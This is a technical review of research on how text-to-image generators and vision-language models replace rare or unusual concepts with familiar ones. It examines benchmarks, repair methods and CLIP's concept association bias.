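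The results also depend on how judges decide whether an image is correct. In some of the published examples, they recognised Shanghai by landmarks such as the Oriental Pearl Tower, and hot tea by the liquid's transparency. By that standard, they would judge a picture of an ordinary Shanghai street to be missing Shanghai.

### Drawing the tea cup first

Zhao and colleagues also built a fix, Mixture of Concept Experts. It leaves SDXL's weights unchanged and changes only the point at which the model receives each part of the prompt. They reasoned that people draw in a sensible order, so a generator might do better if it started with the concept it tends to lose.

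GPT-3.5 selects which concept to draw first, following the rule that containers and backgrounds come before their contents. In the tea cup example, this is the concept that usually disappears, though the rule does not depend on which concept the generator loses. SDXL then starts removing noise with only "a tea cup" as its prompt and saves the unfinished image at every step. Finally, it completes one of these images with the full prompt, "a tea cup of iced coke".

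The result depends on when the switch happens. If SDXL gets the full prompt too early, the glass can return, and if it gets it too late, there may be no coke. To find a good switching step, the repair compares the finished image with each concept:

D = S(image, tea cup) − S(image, iced coke)

S is the higher of two CLIP-based scores, one for the concept's name and one for a short description of its appearance. The next attempt switches earlier if the tea cup scores much higher than the coke, and later if the coke scores much higher. Each attempt narrows the range, as in a binary search, until the difference in scores is small enough or the process has repeated three times. Switching after 20 to 40 percent of the steps gave the best balance between quality and computing time.

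A flaw in the search probably makes the repair look worse than it could be. The score undervalues coke in a tea cup, so a correct image can score as if the coke were missing. The search then switches earlier, which makes the glass more likely to reappear.

Human judges rated 20 new images for each of the 173 pairs. With the repair, 71 pairs (41.1 percent) still had no correct image, compared with 81 (46.8 percent) for DALL-E 3. The repair therefore produced at least one correct image for 102 pairs and DALL-E 3 for 92, a difference too small to rank them. The researchers also tried Attend-and-Excite, which strengthens the model's attention to neglected words, and Anole, which generates images piece by piece instead of by removing noise. One of these two still produced no correct image for 90.7 percent of the pairs, and the other for 73.4 percent.

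Some of those rescues may be luck. If SDXL draws a certain pair correctly 5 percent of the time, it has a 36 percent chance (0.95²⁰) of failing 20 times in a row. A pair selected for that failure would still have a 64 percent chance of at least one success in the next 20 images. Running plain SDXL again on the same pairs would have measured this effect. One alternative system rescued only 16 pairs with 20 new images each, which suggests that luck explains a small part of the 102 rescues, although that system differed from SDXL in other ways too.

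The repair's success rules out the simplest form of the co-occurrence explanation, that SDXL cannot draw coke in a tea cup because its training data contained no examples. The same network, with no further training, drew it when it started with the tea cup. Missing training examples could still explain the failure for some of the 71 pairs that the repair did not fix.

A weaker version of the co-occurrence explanation is still possible. The early steps settle the broad layout of an image, so if "iced coke" introduces a glass at that stage, the words "tea cup" may come too late to change the shape. Training co-occurrence could be why "iced coke" has more influence in those steps. But the repair would work equally well if there were another reason, such as coke being visible in a glass, so it shows that the problem arises in the early steps without identifying the cause.

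*Rare Concept Generation via Counterfactual Inference in Diffusion Models* (2026) presents a method for generating objects with unusual attributes without further training, and argues that earlier methods ignored what the pretrained models could already do. It says models fail on such objects because of "common knowledge bias", which is close to the co-occurrence explanation.

Zhao and colleagues attribute DALL-E 3's result to its finely detailed training captions. If they are right, SDXL's trouble came partly from how well it had learned to connect words to images, a separate factor from how many images of coke in a tea cup were in its training data. But DALL-E 3 differs from SDXL in many other ways, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of the captions.

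### The same pairs on newer open generators

In *Replace in Translation*, Li, Tao and colleagues (2025) used a language model to estimate how likely each pair of concepts from the 2024 dataset was to appear in the same scene. They built 120 prompts from the least likely pairs. These estimates are still guesses about co-occurrence, but the method selects pairs for being unusual rather than because image generators had failed on them.

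SDXL did far better on these prompts than the 2024 baseline would suggest. On average, its images contained 80 percent of the requested concepts. Each prompt had two concepts, and an image missing one still scored 50 percent, so at least 60 percent of the images contained both. DALL-E 3 averaged 85 percent and the newer open generator SANA 86 percent. Oddness alone therefore seems to cause far fewer failures than occurred with the 173 selected pairs. The number of concepts mattered more. With five per prompt, SDXL's average fell to 12 percent and DALL-E 3's to 36 percent.

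These numbers should be read with some caution. Li and colleagues report exactly the same scores that Zhao and colleagues published for the balance between the two concepts in images from SDXL and the 2024 repair, even though the prompts are supposed to be new. The text and the results table are also inconsistent for prompts with mixed numbers of concepts.

One method starts from an ordinary scene, such as iced coke in a glass or tea in a tea cup, and swaps the objects one at a time. After each swap, it checks that everything requested is present. The method reached 91 percent with two concepts and 45 percent with five.

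*Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* (Lei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) adds the control that Zhao and colleagues lacked. It takes 113 rare pairs from the 2024 dataset and compares each with a common counterpart constructed by Gemini 3 Pro. Ten open generators generated images for both sets, and a vision-language model scored each image from 0 to 1 according to whether both concepts were present and in the right relationship.

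| Generator | Common pairs | Rare pairs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL-CoT | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.07 |
| FLUX.2-dev | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Z-image | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.09 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.11 |
| SANA 1.5 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.11 |
| Show-o2 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.14 |
| BAGEL | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.15 |
| Lumina-DiMOO | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.15 |
| OmniGen2 | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.15 |

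Every generator did worse on the rare pairs, so the problem persists in open models. It is much smaller than it was for the generators of 2023, whose failures on these pairs led Zhao and colleagues to collect them. Part of the improvement may come from the prompts, which Gemini wrote, and from a judge that gives partial credit. The 113 pairs probably include the tea cup, but Lei and colleagues report only averages, not results for each pair.

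The gap is consistent with the co-occurrence explanation, but other explanations are possible. The rare pairs, unlike their common counterparts, had a history of failure. Any difficulty other than rarity that made them fail in 2023, such as a container that hides its contents, could still lower their scores today.

BAGEL-CoT, a variant of BAGEL that reasons in text before generating an image, has a gap less than half the size of BAGEL's. Lei and colleagues also replaced the names of objects and attributes with descriptions, as one might write "a small porcelain cup with a handle" for "tea cup". They did this with prompts about altered laws of nature, not with the rare pairs. Scores rose for all ten generators, by 0.09 for FLUX.2-dev and by 0.06 or less for the rest. Names may therefore trigger familiar images, but the effect is small, and a description also gives the generator more detail.

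### Commercial generators in 2025 and 2026

For commercial systems, most of the evidence comes from individual writers who tried a handful of prompts and generally found fast progress. Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* follows five prompts over three years, including an astronaut holding a fox that wears lipstick and a llama with a bell on its tail. Winning the bet required at least one fully correct image in ten for three of the five prompts. DALL-E 2 succeeded on none in June 2022 and tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut. DALL-E 3 succeeded on two in January 2024, and GPT-4o succeeded on all five in June 2025, each on the first try. GPT-4o still failed on a longer prompt that combined a fox, lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper with a set headline and a raven with a key in its mouth. That failure looks more like difficulty tracking many details than a common concept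 replacing a rare one.

Davis (2025), in *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications*, repeated 17 requests with GPT-4o in July 2025. ChatGPT had three tries at each, and Davis described what was wrong after each failed attempt. It failed on four of the requests, down from 11 in November 2024. When asked for a violin without a bridge in 2024, ChatGPT drew one with a bridge three times, but GPT-4o drew it correctly on its first try.

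The four remaining failed requests were for an aeroplane with eagle's wings, a coffee cup full of holes, a bicycle without wheels, and a bicycle with orange pedals. A new request for a bicycle with both pedals visible also failed. The cup held coffee despite its holes, and the bicycles had broken chains or missing pedals, which suggests that the generators represent mechanics poorly. Only the aeroplane resembles the tea cup case, because it kept its ordinary wings. But it also had eagle's wings, so the usual concept appeared alongside the requested one instead of replacing it.

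*An Empirical Study of GPT-4o Image Generation Capabilities* (2025) found that GPT-4o was better than Midjourney v6.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash at drawing several objects with the right colours, numbers and positions, but struggled with uncommon geometric shapes.

In *Image generation*, Marcus reports asking Google's Imagen 4 four times in 2025 for a horse riding an astronaut and getting no correct image. He also asked ChatGPT for a tree on top of a monkey, a new prompt he chose because developers might have trained their systems on the famous astronaut one. ChatGPT drew a tree growing out of the monkey and could not correct the image even after identifying the error.

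By April 2026, OpenAI's newest model, ChatGPT Images 2.0, had drawn a horse on an astronaut, the astronaut on a pelican, and the pelican on a bicycle (Willison, 2026). This is a single image, and its prompt is a variation on two well-known tests, so it shows that the model can produce such a picture but not how often it succeeds.

Such a success also does not mean that the image model's associations have weakened. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a thinking mode that reasons about the prompt and can search the web before producing the final image. A planning step could specify that the coke is in a white porcelain cup with a handle, which could lead to a correct image even if the image model still associates coke more strongly with glasses. BAGEL-CoT's smaller gap on rare pairs suggests that reasoning can help in this way.

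OpenAI launched a newer version, ChatGPT Images 2.5, in September 2026. The early testing in Axios' *Hands on with ChatGPT's new image editor* (2026) covered likenesses of people and pets, editing and speed. None of these tests of commercial generators asked for iced coke in a tea cup, so they do not show whether the failure of 2023 persists in current systems or whether all of them have overcome it.

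### Familiar defaults that persist

The watch is the clearest recent example of a common image replacing a requested one. When Marcus asked Imagen 4 for a watch showing 3:20, it got the time wrong, and Marcus reports that the model remained dreadful at any time other than 10:10, the usual setting in advertisements. The direction of such errors supports the frequency explanation, because a generator that had learned from advertisements would keep returning to 10:10 instead of scattering its mistakes around the dial, as it would if it simply could not place the hands. But Marcus shows only a few images from one 2025 system and does not tally the wrong times.

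Image generators similarly used to draw wine glasses about half full, as photographs usually show them, even when asked to fill them to the brim. The GPT-4o image generator, which OpenAI released in 2025, could draw a full glass. That success alone doesn't show whether the model learned to generalise from other full containers or OpenAI added pictures of full wine glasses after the failure became famous, and either may have happened. *Improving Physical Object State Representation in Text-to-Image Generative Systems* (2025) documents further failures by commercial generators on prompts about the states of objects, and its prompts include a coffee cup filled to the brim.

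Lei and colleagues tested newer commercial systems, though only on scenes that break a law of nature. When the prompt spelled out the expected result, Nano Banana Pro, GPT-Image-1.5 and Seedream 5.0 scored 0.63 to 0.67 on these scenes, compared with 0.91 to 0.95 on ordinary versions of them. The vision-language model Qwen3-VL assigned these scores. The researchers instructed it to look for flaws and mark harshly in the unnatural scenes but to be balanced about the ordinary ones, which must account for some of the gap. Gemini 3 Pro, which received milder instructions, gave the unnatural scenes 0.73 to 0.76 and the ordinary ones 0.89 to 0.93, a smaller but still clear gap.

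How often an image generator succeeds at making an unusual picture seems to depend heavily on the type of change requested. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini to edit ordinary pictures into unusual ones and kept an image only if two annotators independently judged that it showed the requested change and was of acceptable quality. They accepted 90.2 percent of the traffic signs with the wrong shape and 88.9 percent of the animals with the wrong colour. The rate was 50.6 percent for objects facing an unusual way, 38.5 percent for unusual spatial arrangements, and 36.4 percent for animals with a changed number of legs.

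Wang and colleagues consider these rates consistent with generators favouring familiar attributes and layouts. However, rarity in the training data cannot easily explain why the rates differ. Colours were much easier to change than the number of legs, even though people photograph three-legged dogs and nobody has photographed a naturally green tiger. Part of the difference may come from the annotators' checks, because a leg hidden behind another is harder to see than a colour.

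## Captions and answers about images that defy expectation

Pictures of animals with the wrong number of legs are useful for testing vision-language models. If a picture clearly shows a dog with five legs and the model answers four, its answer matches what is usual instead of what the picture shows. The substitution of a pig for a cow may be an error of this kind. Researchers have built many tests in which the picture conflicts with expectation. Models make many errors on these tests, but few are substitutions. In most cases, the model mentions an object that isn't there or states a well-known fact that the picture contradicts.

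### Additions

*Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) introduced CHAIR, an early measure of additions. One version is the share of captions that mention an absent object, and the other is the share of mentioned objects that are absent. On photographs from COCO, a collection that people have captioned and labelled with 80 kinds of object, between 7.4 and 17.7 percent of captions mentioned an absent object, depending on the captioning model. One caption described broccoli and a fork, but the photograph had no fork. Rohrbach and colleagues also trained one network that received only the picture and another that received only the preceding words of the caption. The first predicted a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table. The second ranked "fork" first, so the fork probably came from the language prior.

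They also used a version of COCO in which the object pairs in the test captions never occur together in the training captions. Three of the four models they tried on it hallucinated more. TopDown's rate, for instance, rose from 8.4 to 11.3 percent of captions. The fourth model improved, but its object detector had trained on some of the test images. The co-occurrence explanation predicts the increases, but CHAIR does not distinguish between adding an object and substituting one for another. The fork is an addition, because the caption still mentions the broccoli. Another caption called a black and white animal a cat when it was not one, which is a substitution.

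In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) tested models with yes-or-no questions instead of captions. Their test, POPE, has six questions about each of 500 COCO photographs, three about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent. They chose the absent objects at random, from the most common objects in the collection, or from those that most often appear with the objects in the picture. InstructBLIP, the best of the five models, answered 88.7 percent of questions correctly with random objects, 81.4 percent with common ones and 74.4 percent with co-occurring ones. MiniGPT-4 scored 77.8, 68.3 and 66.6 percent under the same conditions.

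Much of this fall came from objects that are common overall. The co-occurring objects are probably common too, because POPE ranks them by raw joint count. Li and colleagues' tally of hallucinated objects in captions has the same problem. In scenes with a dining table, 56 to 66 percent of hallucinated objects were among the ten that most often accompany dining tables in COCO. But across all scenes, 42 to 55 percent of hallucinated objects were among the ten most common objects overall, so the link with dining tables explains only part of the first figure.

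Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompts Override Vision*, instead used PMI, which corrects for how common each object is. Their benchmark, HalluScope, starts from a varied selection of COCO photographs and has two versions of about 3,000 images each. One takes its candidate objects from COCO's human labels and the other from an object detector. A second detector then checks whether each object is there, and a vision-language model, Qwen2-VL-7B, decides the doubtful cases.

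For each picture, HalluScope scores every absent object c against the objects s that are present:

score(c) = Σₛ max(PMI(c, s), 0)

In an invented example, a baseball scene contains a bat, a belt and a chair, and a baseball cap has a PMI of 3 with the bat, 1 with the belt and −0.5 with the chair. Negative values count as zero, so the cap's total score is 4. The highest-scoring object that passes the check for absence becomes the associated absent object. HalluScope then selects the object in the scene with the highest PMI with that absent object, here the bat, and picks another absent object at random, such as a statue.

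The model must say whether each of these three objects is in the picture. A fourth question is worded as if the associated object were present, for example by asking which logo is on the batter's cap, and the model passes if it does not accept that there is a cap. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the two versions.

| Model | Present object | Random absent object | Associated absent object | Question that assumes the associated object |
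|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 94.9 | 89.2 | 58.5 | 5.9 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 97.6 | 81.1 | 60.4 | 26.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 93.3 | 96.6 | 85.3 | 58.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 94.1 | 95.2 | 80.7 | 64.4 |

InternVL3.5-8B averaged about 95 percent accuracy on present and random absent objects and 69 percent on associated absent ones. Khayatan and colleagues compare the associated objects with the average of the other two groups, but the fairest comparison is between the two kinds of absent object, since "no" is the right answer for both. LLaVA-1.5 wrongly answered "yes" for 11 percent of the random objects and 42 percent of the associated ones. Error rates also roughly quadrupled for the two Qwen models and doubled for Molmo.

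This is good evidence that association between objects leads models to report things that are not there, but the size of the effect is less certain. An object that usually belongs in a scene is more likely than a random one to be present, perhaps small or half hidden, and the checks will have missed some of these objects. Names can also overlap, as in one picture where the detector gave "handbag" a fairly high score for a shopping bag. Such cases make the associated objects look harder than they are. Qwen2-VL's high score has a further problem, because the same model was also used to determine which objects were absent. Any doubtful object that it wrongly classified as present would not have entered the test as an absent one.

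HalluScope also calculates PMI from its own photographs, not from any model's training data. The two sets of values are probably similar for everyday objects, and many models have trained on COCO, but the benchmark cannot show that a model learned a particular association from captions.

The newer Qwen3-VL did much better on the fourth question, at 81.6 percent. Khayatan and colleagues conclude from the fourth question that prompt wording can matter even more than co-occurrence, but HalluScope asks this question only about associated objects. A model might just as readily accept a question about the colour of an absent, unassociated object, such as a statue. In that case, the extra errors would come from deferring to the user rather than from co-occurrence.

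### Why a yes is weak evidence of a swap

Suppose an image shows a spoon beside a plate, and a model wrongly answers yes to "Is there a fork?" The model may still recognise the spoon and answer yes when asked about it too. In that case, it has added a fork rather than substituted one for the spoon.

Some models also answer yes to almost every question. The POPE scores for co-occurring objects imply that LLaVA answers yes for 99.9 percent of present objects and 98.3 percent of absent ones. A yes from LLaVA is therefore only 1.02 times as likely when the object is present, so it is almost no evidence of what the model recognised. For InstructBLIP the rates are 93.3 and 44.6 percent, a ratio of about 2. Training can change this tendency. When Khayatan and colleagues tuned LLaVA-1.5 to prefer answers that fit the picture, its accuracy on associated absent objects rose from 58.5 to 81.3 percent,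 but its accuracy on present objects fell from 94.9 to 84.3 percent. Part of the gain probably came from a greater tendency to answer no.

The wording of a question can also prompt the error. In *Evaluating and Analyzing Relationship Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models*, Wu, Ji and colleagues (2024) showed LLaVA-1.5 a picture of a cat in a soccer kit with a ball. The model wrongly agreed that a soccer player was kicking the ball, but it answered correctly about the same picture when the question named a cat instead.

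Li and colleagues checked whether yes-or-no answers match what models write unprompted. InstructBLIP's captions mentioned 664 of the objects in the questions, and it said yes to all 664 when asked. But it said yes to more than 1,600 of the 3,000 questions in each version of POPE, so most of its yes answers concerned objects its captions had not mentioned. Many of those objects were in the images, but saying yes to an absent object, such as a fork, does not imply that the model would have mentioned it in a caption.

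A caption that names a fork where the spoon lies is much better evidence. Nobody suggested a fork, the model had to choose one word for the utensil from its whole vocabulary, and the caption leaves out the spoon. Follow-up questions like those of Murlidaran and Eckstein could rule out the possibility that the model missed the spoon and separately added a fork. Yes-or-no questions could also help if they covered two objects that compete for the same place, since "yes" to the fork and "no" to the spoon would suggest a swap. HalluScope's pairs don't meet this condition, because a bat and a cap can easily be in the same picture.

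### Stock answers

Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, tested whether models would repeat a familiar fact that the picture contradicts. They used image generators to give 23 birds a third leg and 68 mammals a fifth, and to alter logos on cars and shoes, for example by adding a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo. They used code to alter flags, chess positions, game boards and optical illusions, and to draw grids with one cell that broke the pattern. People reviewed the generated pictures and rejected poor or debatable ones. The questions were neutral, such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

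Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini answered every question about the unaltered subjects correctly. On the altered images, their accuracy averaged 17.05 percent across the seven subjects, ranging from 13.9 percent for GPT-4.1 to 20.3 percent for o4-mini. In 75.7 percent of all responses, the models gave the answer that was right for the unaltered subject, and these responses made up 91 percent of the errors. On the altered animals, which were among the hardest, the models counted the legs correctly 2.1 percent of the time and gave the normal number 94.1 percent of the time. On the logos, they were right 6.1 percent of the time.

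The perfect score on unaltered pictures shows that the models could give the usual numbers, but not that they could count, because the species alone is enough to get every unaltered animal right. Some of the errors could therefore be ordinary miscounts that happen to match the usual answer. For example, missing one of five legs gives four, and a leg is easier to miss than to count twice.

Vo and colleagues then removed the familiar setting by cutting the animals and logos out of their backgrounds and redrawing the flags, boards and grids to look much less like the originals. Average accuracy rose by 21.09 points, to 38.14 percent, and usual answers fell by 40.58 points, to 35.12 percent. Only about half of the lost usual answers became correct, and the rest became other errors, which rose from 7 to 27 percent of responses. Evidently the models counted poorly, and many of their answers had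 come from the familiar setting. Cropping may also have helped by making the altered part larger or easier to find, although Vo and colleagues found that image resolution made little difference.

The grids show that such expectations do not have to come from training. Vo and colleagues invented the pattern, in which the number of circles or tally marks increases toward the centre, so no model could have learned it beforehand. When the models miscounted the odd cell, 56 percent of their answers matched the count implied by the surrounding cells. Some of these matches must be due to chance, since one missing or extra mark is easy to overlook, but a model can clearly pick up an expectation from the picture it is describing.

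For o3, o4-mini and Grok-4, accuracy rose to about 40 percent as reasoning got longer, then declined, while usual answers kept becoming less frequent. This compares different questions, and the longest reasoning may have gone to the hardest ones, so the decline does not prove that extra thinking caused errors. On 36 percent of the questions, o3 used no reasoning tokens. Giving o4-mini tools for cropping and zooming raised its accuracy only slightly, from 23.2 to 25.1 percent, partly because it used them on just 30 percent of the questions. Instructions to double-check the answer, or to rely only on the image, made little difference.

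People working under time limits scored between about 45 and 96 percent, so some of the questions are hard for humans too. Two models with special training in counting, Molmo-72B and Moondream-2B, averaged 36 percent. GPT-5 and Grok-4, the newest models Vo and colleagues tested, did about as poorly as the main five. Both date from 2025, and models have improved a great deal since then, so these scores should not be taken as the error rates of late 2026.

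### Knowledge of one concept and association between two

Vo and colleagues' results on altered animals mostly concern knowledge about a single concept, such as the fact that dogs have four legs, which holds whatever else is in the picture. In a similar case, Wu and colleagues showed a model a one-wheeled motorcycle and asked whether it had two wheels, and the model answered yes. An association between pigs and doughnuts would be different, because it would link two concepts that can each appear without the other.

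The two kinds of expectation differ greatly in strength. Suppose one dog photograph in a million shows five legs, and the visual evidence is 1,000 times more likely if the dog has five legs than if it has four. By Bayes' rule, the odds still favour four legs by 1,000 to 1, so a model that answers "four" may be weighing the evidence sensibly, if its view of the legs is that uncertain. With the earlier example's 3-to-1 prior for a pig beside a doughnut, evidence of the same strength would favour the cow by 333 to 1. These numbers are invented, but any realistic ones would give a similar contrast, because five-legged dogs are far rarer than cows near doughnuts. A model could therefore easily recognise the cow even if it cannot count the fifth leg.

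The two kinds of expectation may also have different sources. Ordinary photographs of standing dogs show that dogs have four legs, but people have little reason to say so in a caption and are more likely to mention the legs when there are three. Word counts from captions could therefore be a very poor measure of how well a model has learned that dogs have four legs, which it could also have learned from text without images. Captions are a more natural source to check for pigs and doughnuts, because people usually name the main things in a picture.

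Some of the altered pictures involve both kinds. Three stripes are part of the Adidas logo, but a shoe of a familiar shape may also lead the model to expect that logo. When Vo and colleagues added the subject's name to each altered image, accuracy dropped by another 2 to 6 points. This suggests that a written name such as "Adidas" can strengthen the expectation by triggering what the model knows about the subject, though it does not show whether the model learned this from text or from captioned pictures.

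HalluScope does test association between separate objects, but only for additions.

### Swaps

The ViLP benchmark, from *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2025), comes closer to testing substitution. It has 300 questions, each with three generated pictures, one that fits the expected answer and two that contradict it. For example, one question states that flamingos often stand on one leg and then asks which pink animal is standing on one leg in the water. When the picture showed a tiger, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.2 Vision all answered "flamingo". All four also answered "camel" for a horse with humps.

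These are real substitutions, because each picture contains one animal and the answer names another. However, the wording pointed to the wrong animal. Without any picture, GPT-4o gave the expected answer to 92 percent of the questions, and to 71 percent when Luo and colleagues removed the opening statement. The camel question is especially leading because it asks which animal stores fat in its humps. A model could recognise the horse and still treat the question as being about camels.

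People answered 98 percent of the questions about the unexpected pictures correctly, compared with 70 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 66 percent for GPT-4o and 35 percent for LLaVA-1.5-13B. Removing the opening statement raised LLaVA's score to 42 percent, as expected if the statement had misled the model, but lowered GPT-4o's to 56 percent. Luo and colleagues suggest that the statement may have helped GPT-4o by clarifying what the question was about.

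They also blurred and pixelated the pictures. Without a picture, GPT-4o gave the expected answer 92 percent of the time. Its accuracy on the unexpected pictures fell quickly as they were degraded, which is consistent with the model falling back on its text prior when the visual evidence is poor. But on the expected pictures, it did worse with a degraded picture than with none. Poor visual evidence can therefore produce errors that the text prior does not predict. This matters for the cow, because the redrawn animal already looked partly like a pig.

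The flamingo case also differs from the cow case because the cues that prompt the error, standing on one leg and being pink, are features of a flamingo rather than things that appear beside one. A closer test would place a tiger next to something that often appears with flamingos, ask only for the animal's name, and then repeat the question with that item removed.

Models can also substitute one relation between objects for another. Wu and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5 correctly answered 71 percent of yes-or-no questions about relations and 78 percent of those about objects. It described a person who was only holding a hair dryer as drying her hair. That error is an addition, because a person can do both at once. Confusing walking a bike with riding it is closer to a substitution, because nobody does both at once.

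Wu and colleagues also compared such errors with how often relations and objects occur together in COCO's captions, a source for LLaVA's later training. They plotted the errors for three examples: a man swinging a bat, a bus and a bike. In each, LLaVA was more likely to wrongly report the relations that most often accompany the example. This links errors to caption counts more directly than HalluScope does, but it covers only three examples, and a relation's count could be high because the relation is common overall rather than because it is associated with the example.

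LLaVA had little trouble telling a bike from a motorbike, even though it confused riding with walking. Wu and colleagues suggest that the captions may explain this, because they contain an average of 3.6 words for objects and only 1.3 for relations. If so, the model has had much more training in telling a cow from a pig than in telling walking from riding, and it should be less likely to substitute one animal for the other.

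## Controlled tests of image-text encoders

LLaVA gets its visual input from CLIP's image encoder. CLIP is easier to test for association than LLaVA because it only scores how well a text fits a picture, so neither preceding words nor a leading question can steer the result toward a fork. Researchers can change one object or one word and measure how the score changes.

### Why a bag of concepts is enough

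During training, the encoder receives a batch of N pictures with their captions. Let uᵢ be the vector for picture i and vⱼ the vector for caption j. Both have length 1, so the dot product uᵢ·vⱼ measures how closely they match. Training minimises the contrastive loss

L = −(1/2N) Σᵢ [ log pᵢ + log qᵢ ]

pᵢ = exp(uᵢ·vᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uᵢ·vⱼ/τ)

qᵢ = exp(uᵢ·vᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ·vᵢ/τ)

Here pᵢ is the probability of picking the right caption for picture i from all N captions, and qᵢ is the probability of picking the right picture for caption i. The number τ sets how much small differences in similarity count. The loss approaches zero when every picture matches its own caption far better than any other.

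Suppose one picture shows a yellow lemon and a purple eggplant, and the other captions in the batch describe dogs, kitchens and beaches. An encoder that records only the set {lemon, eggplant, yellow, purple} will pick the right caption. It would be unable to do so only if the batch also contained "a purple lemon and a yellow eggplant". Both captions would then have the same score, so p could not exceed one half and −log p could not fall below 0.69. Two such captions will rarely appear in the same batch, so training puts little pressure on the encoder to record which colour belongs to which object. Captions that give too few attributes or favour the most salient object can reduce this pressure further, and Gurung (2025) lists both among the properties of training data that make a bag of concepts sufficient.

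The encoder may still record which attribute belongs to which object, even if the model doesn't use that information to match images with captions. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, gave CLIP artificial scenes of two objects and two captions, one correct and one with the attributes swapped. CLIP chose correctly 50 to 58 percent of the time, where chance is 50 percent. But simple linear classifiers, trained on the image vectors alone, identified a given object's attribute correctly in 95 to 99 percent of new cases. Multiplying the text vectors by one learned matrix, with both encoders unchanged, raised caption accuracy to between 94 and 97 percent. Gains were smaller on more realistic captions. For example, accuracy on the word-swapping part of one benchmark rose from 62 to 74 percent.

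The classifiers slightly overstate how well CLIP links attributes to objects. When Koishigarina and colleagues trained encoders to record attributes without linking them to objects, similar classifiers still scored 66 percent on images and 85 percent on text. Even so, CLIP's image vectors evidently contain more information than its matching score reflects. A vision-language model receives those vectors through a trained connector, so it may avoid some of the errors CLIP makes when comparing images with captions.

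### Purple lemons

*When are Lemons Purple?* (Tang, Yamada and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to show clearly that association can determine which error an encoder makes. The test used 494 pictures, each with photographs of two different fruits or vegetables side by side on a white background. CLIP had to complete a sentence such as "In this picture, the color of the lemon is" with red, yellow, purple, green or orange. For a lemon beside an eggplant, it chose purple for the lemon and yellow for the eggplant.

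A repeat of the test used objects in unusual colours, such as a red lemon beside a green eggplant. The table gives percentages of answers.

| Colours | One object, right colour | Two objects, right colour | Two objects, the other object's colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 92.9 | 1.1 | 93.2 |
| Unnatural | about 80 | 43.6 | 51.7 |

Random guessing among five colours would be right 20 percent of the time, so a score of 1.1 percent means that CLIP systematically favours the wrong answer. Tang and colleagues call this concept association bias. They argue that in a picture of a lemon and an eggplant, the word "lemon" already accounts for both the lemon and its yellow colour. "Purple" describes the remaining eggplant better than "yellow" does, so "purple lemon" fits the picture as a whole. When they added the objects' names to the possible answers, CLIP mostly chose names over colours. This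 fits their explanation, since "eggplant" describes an eggplant even better than "purple" does.

With unnatural colours, neither object's name predicts its colour, and CLIP picked between the two colours almost at random. Removing the association therefore removed most of the bias, but CLIP still could not reliably identify the lemon's colour. The underlying fault is that CLIP does not reliably bind colours to objects, which alone would make it wrong about half the time. The association makes it wrong almost always.

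The unnatural pictures came from Stable Diffusion, so they could have differed from the photographs in other ways. Tang and colleagues therefore recoloured the original photographs and found the same pattern. The bias also persisted when they changed the objects' positions, their relative size or the wording of the sentence, even when the sentence said that the colour of the object was *not* purple.

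It is unclear how far this carries over to pigs and doughnuts, because an eggplant is nearly always purple, whereas most pigs in photographs have no doughnut nearby. Tang and colleagues also found the bias with parts of objects, such as a computer's screen or a cat's tail. In a test with related words, the bias was weaker when the words were less strongly associated, though the trend was noisy. They measured association using ConceptNet, a public graph of related words, rather than counts from CLIP's training captions. They also inspected 100 of CLIP's errors on colour questions about ordinary photographs and attributed roughly 50 to this bias. In one, CLIP answered that a banana was black when the picture also contained black-and-white portraits.

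### The same data, different training objectives

Tang and colleagues compared CLIP with models that learn partly or wholly by other objectives. A matching objective trains a model to judge whether a text belongs to a picture, while processing the two together. An autoregressive objective trains it to write the text one token at a time. They summarised the results with a score:

bias = (share of answers with the other object's colour − share with the right colour + 1) / 2

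A score of 0.5 means both answers are equally common, and 1 means the model always names the other object's colour. These are the results for natural colours:

| Model and objective | Right colour (%) | Other object's colour (%) | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, contrastive | 1.1 | 93.2 | 0.96 |
| BLIP, contrastive | 8.6 | 87.9 | 0.90 |
| BLIP, matching | 12.3 | 84.1 | 0.86 |
| BLIP, autoregressive | 43.8 | 47.1 | 0.52 |
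| BLIP-2, contrastive | 13.8 | 84.0 | 0.85 |
| BLIP-2, matching | 33.0 | 62.7 | 0.65 |
| BLIP-2, autoregressive | 35.9 | 55.8 | 0.60 |
| BLIP-2 with the language model FlanT5 | 60.4 | 37.7 | 0.39 |
| OFA, autoregressive only | 85.5 | 7.8 | 0.11 |

OFA had the least bias, but it differs from CLIP in too many ways to attribute this to its training objective alone. The three BLIP rows make a better comparison because they show results for three parts of one model that were trained together. Their bias ranges from 0.52 to 0.90, although the association between eggplants and purple in the training data was presumably much the same for all three. Training co-occurrence can therefore be only part of the cause, and how the model combines picture and text also matters a great deal.

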